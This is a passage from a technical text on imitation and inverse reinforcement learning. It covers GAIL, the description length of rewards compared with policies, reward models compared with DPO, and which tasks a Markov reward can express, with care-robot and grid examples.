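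A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly must also copy the expert's action probabilities, including choices that were arbitrary. Dividing ρ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in *s* gives the probability of *a* in that state, so only one policy can have a given occupancy measure, apart from its behaviour in states it never visits. An exact match is also the wrong target when recordings are few, because in a large task they contain only a tiny share of the possible state-action pairs, and matching them exactly would rule out all the others.

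Ho and Ermon therefore replace the list of features with a discriminator like the one in the Playroom experiments, except that it compares state-action pairs. They call the method generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). If D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the learner, the learner tries to minimise, and the discriminator to maximise,

E_learner[ log D(s, a) ] + E_expert[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH,

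where H is the causal entropy of the learner's policy and λ is its weight. Training repeats three steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy and records the states and actions.
2. The discriminator trains on these pairs and the expert's.
3. The learner takes a small reinforcement learning step, with log D as the cost, towards pairs that the discriminator takes for the expert's.

With the best possible discriminator, the first two terms equal the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. This divergence measures how much they differ and is zero only when they are identical. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) also gives the objective as this divergence minus the entropy term.

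Abbeel and Ng's method fits the same scheme, with a discriminator that can only use weighted sums of fixed features. If the weight vector has length at most 1, the largest difference such a discriminator can find equals the distance ‖μ_E − μ‖. Syed and Schapire's game corresponds to weights that are never negative and add up to 1, for which the largest difference is the learner's worst shortfall on any single feature.

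Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behaviour cloning and with versions of both feature-based methods on nine simulated control tasks. The experts were programs trained on the true reward, so performance could be scored on a scale from random behaviour to the expert's. On the simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, the feature-based methods mostly came close to the expert. On Ant, a task with a four-legged walker, they did worse than acting at random. GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance on the harder tasks. On the hardest task, making a humanoid walk, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while cloning never passed 60 per cent.

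Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, Reacher. GAIL also needs a lot of practice in the environment, about as much as it took to train the experts from the true reward.

The discriminator serves as a reward during training, but it doesn't describe what the expert wants. If the learner matches the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs 50 per cent for every pair, which is a constant reward that any policy would maximise. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as an IRL method.

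The learner regains some freedom when actions are removed from the discriminator's inputs. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) does this by comparing only transitions from one state to the next. In the example of the lift with two identical call buttons, GAIL would push the learner towards the expert's button, but a discriminator given only the lift's arrival would favour neither.

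### Is this still mimicry?

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano argues that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is a form of imitation, even though it uses rewards. He compares it with his own scheme, in which a classifier learns to tell a human from an AI system while the system learns to pass as the human. The two procedures match almost step for step. Abbeel and Ng's reward function acts as the classifier, and their reinforcement learner searches for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's.

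Christiano concludes that the algorithm can never do better than the expert and will reproduce every quirk that a weighted sum of the features can measure. If a driver carelessly strays onto the verge 5 per cent of the time, and the verge is one of the features, the learner will stray too. This conclusion holds for a mixture that matches the expert exactly, but a single policy on the list may do better. A person who knows that only the left lane matters could pick the policy that earns 10 instead of the expert's 6. The learner also doesn't imitate actions unless the features are detailed enough to force it to.

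Christiano's main concern is a learner that cannot do everything the expert does. Abbeel and Ng rule this case out by assuming that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for each reward. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star but the learner cannot. The classifier may learn that whoever collects a star is human. A learner trained on this rule will chase stars and score few points, even if it could have scored as many as the human. Abbeel and Ng's version offers some protection because it keeps its earlier policies and can return to one that scored well, if it has already found one.

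Christiano would fix this by changing the demonstration. The human looks at what the classifier has learned, stops collecting stars, and tries to score as highly as possible without being recognisable. The classifier then trains again and has to find another difference. If the classifier is linear, the human may be able to read the difference from its weights, but this would be much harder with a neural network. Christiano considers the need for such adjustments the main weakness of mimicry, because imitating someone is often harder than reaching the same goal by other means.

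## Is a reward function a shorter description of a task than a policy?

A reward function can be much shorter than a policy, provided that the dynamics and a planning program are already available. Abbeel and Ng wrote that reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that a reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, ahead of a policy or a value function. They did not try to prove this. Succinctness can be tested by counting bits, separately from whether a reward still works in a new environment.

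Abbeel and Ng also pointed to research on movement, in which simple rewards, usually written by hand, often explain complicated behaviour. Hogan (1984) explained primate limb movements with a single principle, that they minimise jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A list of the right muscle commands for every position of an arm would be much longer than this principle.

### Counting bits in a grid

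The 128 by 128 grid in Abbeel and Ng's experiment has 16,384 cells. A policy table that gives one of four actions for each cell needs two bits per cell, or 32,768 bits. The reward has only 64 weights, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells, and about six of them are non-zero in a typical grid. If six bits identify a block and eight bits give its weight precisely enough, the whole reward takes 84 bits, and the policy table is about 390 times as long.

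But a table is a wasteful way to store a policy. In the 10 by 10 grid, "go right until the last column, then go up" replaces a table of 99 entries. The comparison is fairer if the policy uses the same 64 blocks as the reward, and Abbeel and Ng tried this in two ways. In each block, one learner always took the action that the expert had chosen most often there, which gives a policy of just 128 bits. The other chose its actions at random, with the expert's frequencies for that block. Neither learner reached the expert's performance, however many demonstrations it had, because no policy of this form was good enough.

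A policy with one action per block fails because the best action depends on where in the block the agent is. Suppose a block in the middle of the grid has by far the highest reward, so the best plan is to go there and stay. The agent should go right from the block's left edge and left from its right edge, and an agent that always goes right will leave the block. The reward function needs only one number for all 256 cells of the block, and the planner works out the directions.

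### What the planner and the dynamics contribute

The 84 bits leave out the dynamics of the grid and the planner, and a full count has to include both.

One way to make such a count is to define the length of a description as the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces the object. This is known as Kolmogorov complexity. For a policy without randomness, two inequalities then hold, apart from a small constant:

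length(policy) ≤ length(reward) + length(dynamics) + length(planner),

length(shortest reward that explains the policy) ≤ length(policy).

A program that contains the reward, the dynamics and the planner can compute the policy, so the policy's shortest description is at most slightly longer than those three combined. If several policies are optimal, the program produces the one that the planner's tie-breaking rule selects. A policy can also be used to define a reward, which is 1 whenever the agent chooses the policy's own action and 0 otherwise. Only that policy is optimal under this reward, and a program for the reward can be only slightly longer than one for the policy. The expert's true reward may be longer than this one.

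A self-contained description of one task is no shorter with a reward, because a program for the policy can also store the reward, dynamics and planner and compute the policy from them. Rewards save space when several tasks share the same dynamics and planner. If the dynamics and planner together take 10,000 bits and each reward takes 84, ten self-contained policy programs take 100,840 bits, while ten rewards with one shared copy of the dynamics and planner take 10,840.

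Rewards also save space by leaving computation for later. Abbeel and Ng's planner used value iteration, which repeatedly sweeps the whole grid, updating each cell's value from those of its neighbours. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99, about 460 sweeps guarantee that the error falls to 1 per cent of its original size. Every sweep evaluates four actions in each of 16,384 cells. The planner therefore makes about 30 million evaluations before the agent takes a step, whereas an agent with a policy table only has to look up the action.

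Describing the expert's arbitrary habits takes extra bits. If an expert in the 10 by 10 grid settled each of the 81 ties between "up" and "right" with one coin toss and kept to the result, describing its policy would normally take about 81 bits on top of the reward, dynamics and planner. Only someone who wants to predict the expert needs those bits.

### Simple rules, complicated policies

Theorists have studied how much computation a short reward can leave to the planner by asking how large a neural network or logic circuit must be to represent the policy directly. They compare the policy with the reward and dynamics together, which is a stricter test than comparing it with the reward alone.

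Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a task in which the state *s* is a single number between 0 and 1. There are two actions:

- action 0 leads to 2s, without its whole part;
- action 1 leads to 2s + 2^(−H), without its whole part.

Here H is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. In binary, doubling a number moves every digit one place to the left, and action 1 also adds a 1 in place H. The agent earns a point whenever the first digit is 1, and loses a small amount each time it takes action 1.

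With H = 4, suppose the state is 0.10110 in binary. Action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 to 0.0111. The extra 1 moves into first place three steps later and earns a point worth more than the fee, even after discounting. If the fifth digit of the state had already been 1, there would have been no reason to choose action 1. The best policy is therefore to choose action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of the state is 0.

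The dynamics of each action, plotted against *s*, consist of at most three straight lines. The policy switches back and forth between the actions and has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 2,048 for γ = 0.9 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. Even an approximate policy needs many pieces. For any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92 per cent of the best possible total, the number needed grows exponentially with H. A network with a fixed number of layers would need a width exponential in H to represent such a policy.

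Planning a few steps ahead lets the network represent a simpler function. Dong and colleagues prove that if the agent searches *k* steps ahead and then relies on a stored estimate of Q, the estimate needs only about 1/2^k as many pieces. But searching every sequence of actions takes about 2^k times as long.

The theorem is about the size of networks. The policy "choose action 1 if digit H + 1 is 0" is still very short, and a program that can read binary digits could carry it out directly. A shallow network has to build it from many straight lines. Whether the policy counts as complicated therefore depends on the language it is written in.

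Dong and colleagues also generated tasks at random to see whether complicated policies arise without such careful design. The dynamics of each action had at most four pieces, and runs lasted ten steps. Of 1,000 such tasks, 8.6 per cent had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. With a generator that made the dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7 per cent of tasks had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

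Dong and colleagues then examined one random task whose best policy had 765 pieces. DQN, a standard algorithm that learns Q with a neural network, failed to find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units and a million runs. When the agent also looked three steps ahead using learned dynamics, it came close to the best total reward. In more realistic simulations, such as turning a cube in a robot hand, they found no case where a sufficiently large network seemed unable to represent the best Q-function.

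Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, built a task around the logic puzzle 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* variables, each true or false, and *n* clauses. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "variable 5 is false", and holds if at least one is met. The agent can give up at the start and receive 0.5 points. Otherwise it sets the variables one by one and receives 1 point if every clause holds at the end, and 0 if not.

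The reward and dynamics are simple here because checking the clauses and writing down one variable are both easy. Trying is the best first action if and only if the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether it has one is NP-complete. No known method does this quickly for every puzzle, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Feng and Zhong prove that a network with a fixed number of layers and a moderate width can represent the reward and the dynamics. Under a standard but unproven assumption, no such network can represent the best policy.

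The policy can again be described briefly as trying every combination of values and giving up if none works, but with 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. A planner that starts from the reward faces the same difficulty, so a short reward does not make the puzzle easier to solve. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that if one computing budget is sufficiently larger than another, there is a task whose best policy fits within the larger budget, while every policy that fits within the smaller one does far worse.

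Abbeel and Ng's presupposition also ranks the reward function above the value function, and the theory shows a gap in complexity between these two as well. In another of Feng and Zhong's tasks, the agent works out the gates of a logic circuit one at a time and earns a reward if the final output is 1. The best policy needs no foresight, because the agent can pick any gate whose inputs are ready, but finding the value of the starting state requires predicting the circuit's output. That problem is P-complete, and computer scientists doubt that P-complete problems can be solved in a few steps, even by many processors working at once. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) applies the result to language models, suggesting that a network may need more sequential reasoning to estimate values than it can do in one pass.

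Policy and value also differ in simple tasks. In the 10 by 10 grid, the expert's policy divides the cells into two regions, "right" and "up", but the value has 19 levels, from 0 to −18. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) measures the two separately and defines a policy's complexity by its regions and the boundaries between them.

Feng and Zhong tested their ranking on four simulated robots, including a humanoid and a four-legged walker. They recorded trained agents and fitted networks of various sizes to the reward, dynamics, policy and Q-function. After they scaled each error by how much the target varied, the error was always largest for Q and second largest for the policy. However, each policy came from a trained network, so a network could represent it, and it was not necessarily the best policy for the task.

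### How a short description could help a learner

A description of *b* bits can distinguish at most 2^b objects, so a learner that considers only short descriptions has fewer candidates to tell apart. Suppose a learner chooses among N policies and picks one that agrees with the expert in all of *n* recorded states, drawn independently from those the expert visits. If the expert's own policy is among the candidates and never randomises, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

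error rate on the expert's states ≤ ( ln N + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

The 128 by 128 grid has 4^16,384 possible policy tables. The learner needs about 2.3 million examples to guarantee an error rate of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent probability. If it considers only policies that are optimal for some 84-bit reward, there are at most 2^84 candidates, and about 6,100 examples are enough. Feng and Zhong make the same connection between the number of candidates and the number of samples for reinforcement learning in general, where the samples required by typical guarantees grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

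A small set of candidates helps only if it contains a good policy. Policies with one fixed action per block are also easy to tell apart, because there are only 2¹²⁸ of them. With few demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng's block-by-block learners did better than the learner that repeated the expert's recorded actions, but they stopped improving as demonstrations were added. Short rewards give a better set because every policy in it is the best for some goal, however detailed its actions have to be.

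### Are rewards easier to learn for language models?

Companies that train chatbots also choose between learning a reward and learning a policy. After its initial training, a language model produces pairs of answers, and people mark the answer they prefer in each pair. In the *two-stage* method, developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores whole answers, and then improve the language model by reinforcement learning on the scores. In the *direct* method, they skip the reward model and train the language model to make the preferred answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a well-known version of the direct method. The language model is the policy in both methods. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next word or part of a word.

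*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why the two-stage method usually works better than the direct one. The reward model learns from the same comparisons as the direct method, so it cannot add information about what people prefer. The paper proves that both methods produce the same policy if the optimisation is exact and the reward models can express the same set of rewards as the policies. This resembles Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result that IRL over an unrestricted set of rewards is equivalent to cloning.

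Swamy and colleagues point out that Ng and Russell, in arguing for IRL, implicitly assume that there are far fewer possible rewards than policies. But developers usually build the reward model from the same kind of network as the language model, and it is often at least as large, so the number of possible rewards and policies doesn't immediately explain the difference either.

Swamy and colleagues tested both methods on summarising online posts, using the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser. In the two-stage version, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers used DPO to train the language model on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage version had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap hardly changed when they trained on smaller fractions of the data.

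Several explanations for the difference did not fit the results. Nearly tripling the number of samples barely raised the win rate, though it should have helped if extra samples made optimisation easier. Training only on summaries from one model should have removed any advantage that reward models gained from more varied data, but the second stage still brought an improvement. Both methods also had the same penalty for moving away from the starting model. Swamy and colleagues accept that these factors may contribute to the difference, but not that they fully explain it.

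They propose instead that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions when these fit the data, even if they are large enough to represent complicated ones. The reward model therefore learns a fairly simple reward, and reinforcement learning searches only among policies that are best for such rewards. This is the same argument as for the 84-bit rewards in the grid, except that the network's tendency towards simplicity replaces an explicit limit on length.

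Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A learner can infer the reward just from seeing that routes which reach the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others. Learning the policy from comparisons requires evidence about which direction is best in every cell. Every policy corresponds to some reward, but the direct method still has to learn the policy. The logarithm of a policy's action probabilities is close to Q, which already includes the consequences of later steps, and getting from a reward to Q or to a policy takes planning.

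Three tests support the proposal:

- Reward models much smaller than the language model were about as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models of the same size. Larger ones were no better.
- When the summaries had only two words, writing required almost no planning and should have been about as simple as judging. The advantage of the two-stage method fell to about 1 percentage point at most.
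- In the last test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a reference summary written by a person. Anyone who knows the reference well enough to score a summary could copy it, so judging is no simpler than writing. The two-stage method brought no improvement here, although more direct training still raised the score slightly.

The last two results are good evidence because they follow from the proposal and not from other explanations. But each test also changed something else. GPT-4o, rather than people, ranked the two-word summaries, and the reward model may have learned ROUGE-L poorly. The proposal also implies that the advantage will disappear with enough data, which the experiments did not show. Swamy and colleagues suspect that summarisation would need far more data than they had.

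Later work supports part of this account and disputes another part. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) describes a theoretical case in which learning the reward first takes fewer comparisons than learning the policy directly. In this case, the reward depends on only a few of many features, as in Abbeel and Ng's grid. The paper also cites evidence that a fine-tuned reward model can work well with about 4 to 8 per cent of its features.

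*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model trained by the direct method can learn to recognise correct answers without learning the harder skill of writing them. This rules out a common explanation for why scores taken from a language model's own probabilities are often less accurate than those of a separate reward model. The paper also tests the claim on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These cycles are easy to check but hard to find. Models trained to score them with their own probabilities learned to recognise valid cycles without being able to produce them.

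This weakens Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why separate reward models were more accurate in their experiments. There is still a case for a second stage, because a model that can recognise a good answer but not write one can benefit from searching for it. *DDO-RM* (2026) concludes from the debate that learning the reward first can help if the reward is easier to represent or estimate than the policy, but direct learning can be better if none of the candidate rewards fits what people want.

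### When the policy is simpler

A reward may be short largely because of its features. The 84 bits for the 128 by 128 grid are enough only because the learner already knows how the grid divides into blocks, and because Abbeel and Ng assigned the rewards block by block. With a separate eight-bit weight for every cell, the reward would take 131,072 bits, four times as many as the policy table. A separate weight for every pair of cell and action would allow any reward, but would take 524,288 bits. Abbeel and Ng named constructing features automatically as an important problem for later work.

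In driving, a reward function can treat "collision" as a single feature only after another program has turned camera images into the positions of cars. That program may be far longer than the reward function's list of weights. A policy can use the same positions, so the program adds to the length of both descriptions, which can make the difference between them seem unimportant.

When only one block in the grid carries a reward, the policy "go to that block and stay there" is about as short as the reward function. Abbeel and Ng discarded grids with fewer than two rewarded blocks as uninteresting, so their comparison leaves out the grids with the simplest policies.

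The dynamics can also take longer to describe than the policy or the reward. A thermostat follows the policy "heat when the temperature is below 19 degrees". A reward for a comfortable temperature is just as short, but a planner using it also needs a model of how heat moves through the building. Dong and colleagues note that dynamics can be arbitrarily complicated while Q stays simple, for instance when the reward depends on only a few parts of the state. Feng and Zhong accept that their ranking fails for some tasks, though they consider these tasks unusual.

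The true reward can be longer than the policy, even without counting the dynamics. Suppose a firm pays a worker a different amount for scanning each of 10,000 kinds of parcel, and the worker can only scan a parcel or skip it. The best policy is to scan every parcel, while the true reward is a list of 10,000 payments. A reward of 1 per scan explains the worker's behaviour equally well and is much shorter, so a learner that prefers short rewards would choose it and never find the list. That reward is enough for this job, but it would not determine which parcels to scan if there were time for only half of them.

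## Can every task be written as a reward function?

Some tasks can't be written as a reward function, at least if the reward depends only on the current state and action. Researchers call such a reward *Markov*. A Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal by rewarding only the actions that policy takes. But many instructions allow several ways of doing a task and rule out others, and some of these instructions can't be expressed as a Markov reward.

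The *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. To examine it, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, defined tasks without mentioning reward, in three ways:

- A *set of acceptable policies*.
- An *ordering of policies*, for example into great, good and bad ones.
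- An *ordering of trajectories*, the possible runs of states and actions. "Reach the goal safely within 30 steps, or at least the subgoal within 20" ranks runs in this way.

A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the highest possible value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. It expresses an ordering of policies if their values follow that order, and an ordering of runs if their total rewards do. Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies and prove that each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward expresses.

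### A task with two states

Their proof uses two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. For example, a care robot might visit a patient every morning and evening and either give a pill or skip it. The patient needs exactly one pill a day, at either time. The state is the time of day. Evening follows morning whatever the robot does, so its actions don't affect the state transitions.

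The robot has four deterministic policies. Giving the pill only in the morning or only in the evening is acceptable, while giving two pills a day or none is not. Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. One gives a pill in the morning and the other skips it, so both actions must be optimal in the morning, and the same is true in the evening. Any combination of these actions is then optimal too, including giving two pills a day or none.

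A little algebra confirms this. Because the robot's actions don't affect which state comes next, a policy's value is the sum of two parts. M is the discounted total of the morning rewards and depends only on the morning action, and E is the same for the evening. Therefore

V(give, skip) + V(skip, give) = M(give) + E(skip) + M(skip) + E(give) = V(give, give) + V(skip, skip).

If both values on the left equal the highest possible value V\*, the two on the right add up to 2V\*. Neither can exceed V\*, so both must equal it.

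One could relax the definition to let the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. The equation still rules out a reward function for this task, because the left side would be larger than the right. The relaxed definition helps if the patient needs *at least* one pill a day. With a reward of 1 per pill and γ = 0.9 per visit, two pills a day have a value of 10, a morning pill 5.3, an evening pill 4.7 and no pills 0.

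According to Abel and colleagues, changing the dynamics or the discount factor does not make the original two-state task expressible. Their other example of an inexpressible task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, with the agent's position as the state. If moves sometimes fail, so that the agent can end up in any cell under each of the four acceptable policies, all four are optimal only if every action is optimal in every cell, which would make moving at random optimal too.

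Other tasks can't be written as reward functions either, but for a less important reason. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches have the same value under every reward function, so no reward function can express a task in which one is acceptable and the other is not.

A designer who knows the dynamics and can list the acceptable policies can use a linear program to find a suitable reward or show that none exists. This works because a policy's value is a sum of the rewards weighted by its occupancy measure, so each requirement on the policies' values is a linear condition on the rewards. Abel and colleagues ran this check on random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward, and the share of such tasks rose as the acceptable policies became less alike.

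### Adding memory to the state

The pill task can be written as a reward function if the state also records whether the patient has had a pill today. There are then three states: morning, evening after a pill, and evening without one. In the evening, the robot earns 1 if it gives a pill to a patient who hasn't had one or gives none to a patient who has. The optimal policies for this reward give exactly one pill every day.

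Many everyday tasks need a memory of this kind. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of rewarding coffee delivery only if someone has asked for coffee and not yet received it. Algorithms can work out the extra states. *Rewarding Behaviors* presents one that turns a task with history-dependent rewards into an equivalent task with Markov rewards, and *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) constructs the smallest equivalent task.

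Recording past events in the state increases the number of states. To enforce "no pill if there were three in the last six days", a robot that gives at most one pill a day has to distinguish 64 possible histories. Remembering 20 yes-or-no events takes over a million states. The rule may still be short, so the description length of the reward need not grow much, but the planner has many more states to consider.

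Someone also has to observe the events that the memory records. If a relative sometimes gives the patient a pill between visits, a record of the robot's own actions is not enough.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses *reward machines*, which assign rewards according to a finite summary of the run so far. Because their memory is finite, they can't express goals about infinite sequences, such as returning to a charging station infinitely often. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can express such goals, but no single alternative covers every task. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal and proves that reward machines, temporal logic and three others can each express a task that the other four cannot.

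### Trade-offs, risk and what remains possible

A stricter test is whether a reward ranks all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate (2024) prefer this test in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. They examine three kinds of task.

For a task with several objectives, a single Markov reward can rank the policies correctly only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of the objectives with fixed weights. Suppose a robot serves two patients and its owner judges it by the score of the worse-served patient. A policy that earns 4 points for each patient should rank above one that earns 10 for one patient and nothing for the other, whichever patient it favours. With equal weights of 1, the fair policy scores 8 and each lopsided policy scores 10. Shifting weight towards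 either patient raises the score of the policy that favours that patient, so no such shift ranks the fair policy first.

The same result shows that, except in trivial cases, no reward function can express strict priorities between objectives or the aim of maximising one objective while keeping another above a minimum. Nor can a fixed reward express the aim in Syed and Schapire's game, where a learner's score is its worst shortfall on any feature. Their algorithm changes the feature weights in every round.

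According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some combination of Markov rewards used together. For the care robot, one reward could count the pills given and another the pills skipped, and an acceptable policy would need a discounted total of at least 4 on each. With γ = 0.9, both acceptable policies pass, with totals of 5.3 and 4.7, while the other two fail, with totals of 10 and 0. A robot that tosses a coin at every visit also passes, with an average total of 5 on each, so these rewards single out the acceptable policies only among deterministic ones.

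Aversion to risk is also hard to express. Skalse and Abate describe a choice between a certain 5 points and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would take the certain 5. Economists model this by applying a curve, such as a square root, to the total, which gives the certain option 2.24 and the gamble 1.66 on average. But if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order and γ is at least 0.5, one total must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so no Markov reward can reproduce the curved totals for every run. It may be possible in a particular environment, such as one where only one route leads to each state, but the designer would need to know that environment in detail.

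*Modal* tasks concern what an agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". If the designer knows the building, a reward can penalise every door that locks behind the robot. In another building, the same reward may penalise harmless doors and miss the ones that lock. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has a suitable Markov reward in any one environment, but that a single Markov reward works in all environments only if the task doesn't really depend on the dynamics. Specialised reinforcement learning algorithms can handle some tasks of all three kinds.

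### When a reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, it always leads to a gamble that is at least as good. A Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

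- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
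- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four conditions are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. They are enough to give every complete history a number, and the reward for a step is the amount by which the step raises that number. This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. With the fifth condition, the reward no longer has to depend on earlier steps, and the factor in that condition serves as the discount factor.

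The pill task violates the fifth condition, under which adding a first step can weaken or remove a preference but never reverse it. Giving the evening pill is better if no pill was given that morning and worse if one was, so no single preference about the evening fits both mornings.

Some risk-averse goals also can't be written as a reward function. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the designer scores a policy by its average total reward minus three times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1 and so scores 1, but the agent must remember the first reward. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) provides this kind of memory by adding a running quantity,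 or "stock", to the state.

Bowling and colleagues regard transitivity as straightforward, but completeness is open to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals that a person cannot compare. Someone torn between justice and mercy may prefer neither without being indifferent. If they were indifferent, a slight improvement to either option would make them prefer it.

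Goals with a minimum requirement can violate independence. Suppose a delivery firm maximises profit but requires an average safety score of at least 0. It prefers a plan with a profit of 5 and a safety score of 0 to one with a profit of 10 and a score of −1. Now mix each plan equally with a third that has no profit and a score of 1. The first mixture has an average profit of 2.5. The second has an average profit of 5 and an average safety score of 0, which meets the requirement, so the firm now prefers the second.

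*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses such cases to argue that the theorem covers too few biological goals. It accepts that having several drives, such as hunger and thirst, is not a problem in itself. A fixed rule can combine them into one number, and weights that change with circumstances can become part of the state.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) instead applies the independence condition only to randomness in the environment, so an agent can value randomness in its own choices. In maximum causal entropy models, an agent with two equally good actions gains log 2, or about 0.69, by choosing between them with equal probability. Under the full independence condition, this random choice would be worth no more than either action.

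Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, question continuity. If a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points, an agent will accept a collision risk of just under 1 in 1,000 to gain one point. Raising the penalty to a million only lowers the threshold to 1 in a million. A designer who would accept no extra risk for any gain needs two rewards in order of priority, safety first and everything else second. However, a car that followed this order strictly would never drive if every trip carried some risk.

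People often violate the classical conditions in experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so people may have rational goals and still act irrationally. This reply defends the theorem but is less helpful for a method that can learn only from behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people's preferences change over time and depend on how the options are presented.

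In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat the conditions as choices about how to represent a goal, and leave open which other sets of conditions are worth adopting. Markov rewards remain attractive partly because they are easy to plan with.

### What inverse reinforcement learning does when no reward fits

Skalse and Abate observe that most reward-learning algorithms search only among Markov rewards. Such an algorithm will return a Markov reward even if none expresses the expert's task. This problem is separate from reward ambiguity because none of the candidate rewards is right.

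Suppose a care robot learns from nurses, half of whom always give the daily pill in the morning and half in the evening. The recordings contain only the time of day and the action, and giving and skipping are equally common at both times. Maximum causal entropy IRL then infers a reward under which both actions are equally good, and its policy gives the pill with probability one half at every visit. On a quarter of days the patient receives two pills, and on another quarter none.

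The usual guarantee does not ensure that the robot performs the task correctly. The robot's policy matches the nurses' feature expectations for every state-action pair, so its value gap is zero under every Markov reward. A robot that gave half its patients two pills every day and the other half none would match those expectations equally well. Behaviour cloning from the same recordings would also choose at random with equal odds, because the state omits information needed for the task.

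If all the nurses give the pill in the morning, IRL can find a reward under which their policy is the only optimal one, for instance 1 for giving the pill in the morning and 1 for skipping it in the evening. With γ = 0.9, the nurses' policy has a value of 10, giving two pills a day 5.3, giving none 4.7, and giving one only in the evening 0. The reward therefore ranks the evening-only policy, which is acceptable, below both unacceptable ones. With this reward, a robot that misses its morning visit will also skip the evening pill.

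IRL could search among rewards that depend on history. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* names this as a next step, for the case where the relevant patterns are given but their rewards are unknown. A designer would still have to guess which past events the expert takes into account. The designer cannot use the linear program of Abel and colleagues to find out in advance that a Markov reward will fail, because it needs the full list of acceptable policies and demonstrations show only the ones the experts used.

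## Can the expert's reward be recovered from behaviour?

Behaviour in a single environment never completely determines the expert's reward, even if the observer knows the expert's whole policy. The observer can rule out many candidate rewards by knowing how the expert makes mistakes, or by watching the same expert in a second environment. Apprenticeship learning can match the expert's results without finding the reward, but someone who wants to know what a person or an animal is trying to achieve needs the reward itself.

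### The rewards that explain a policy

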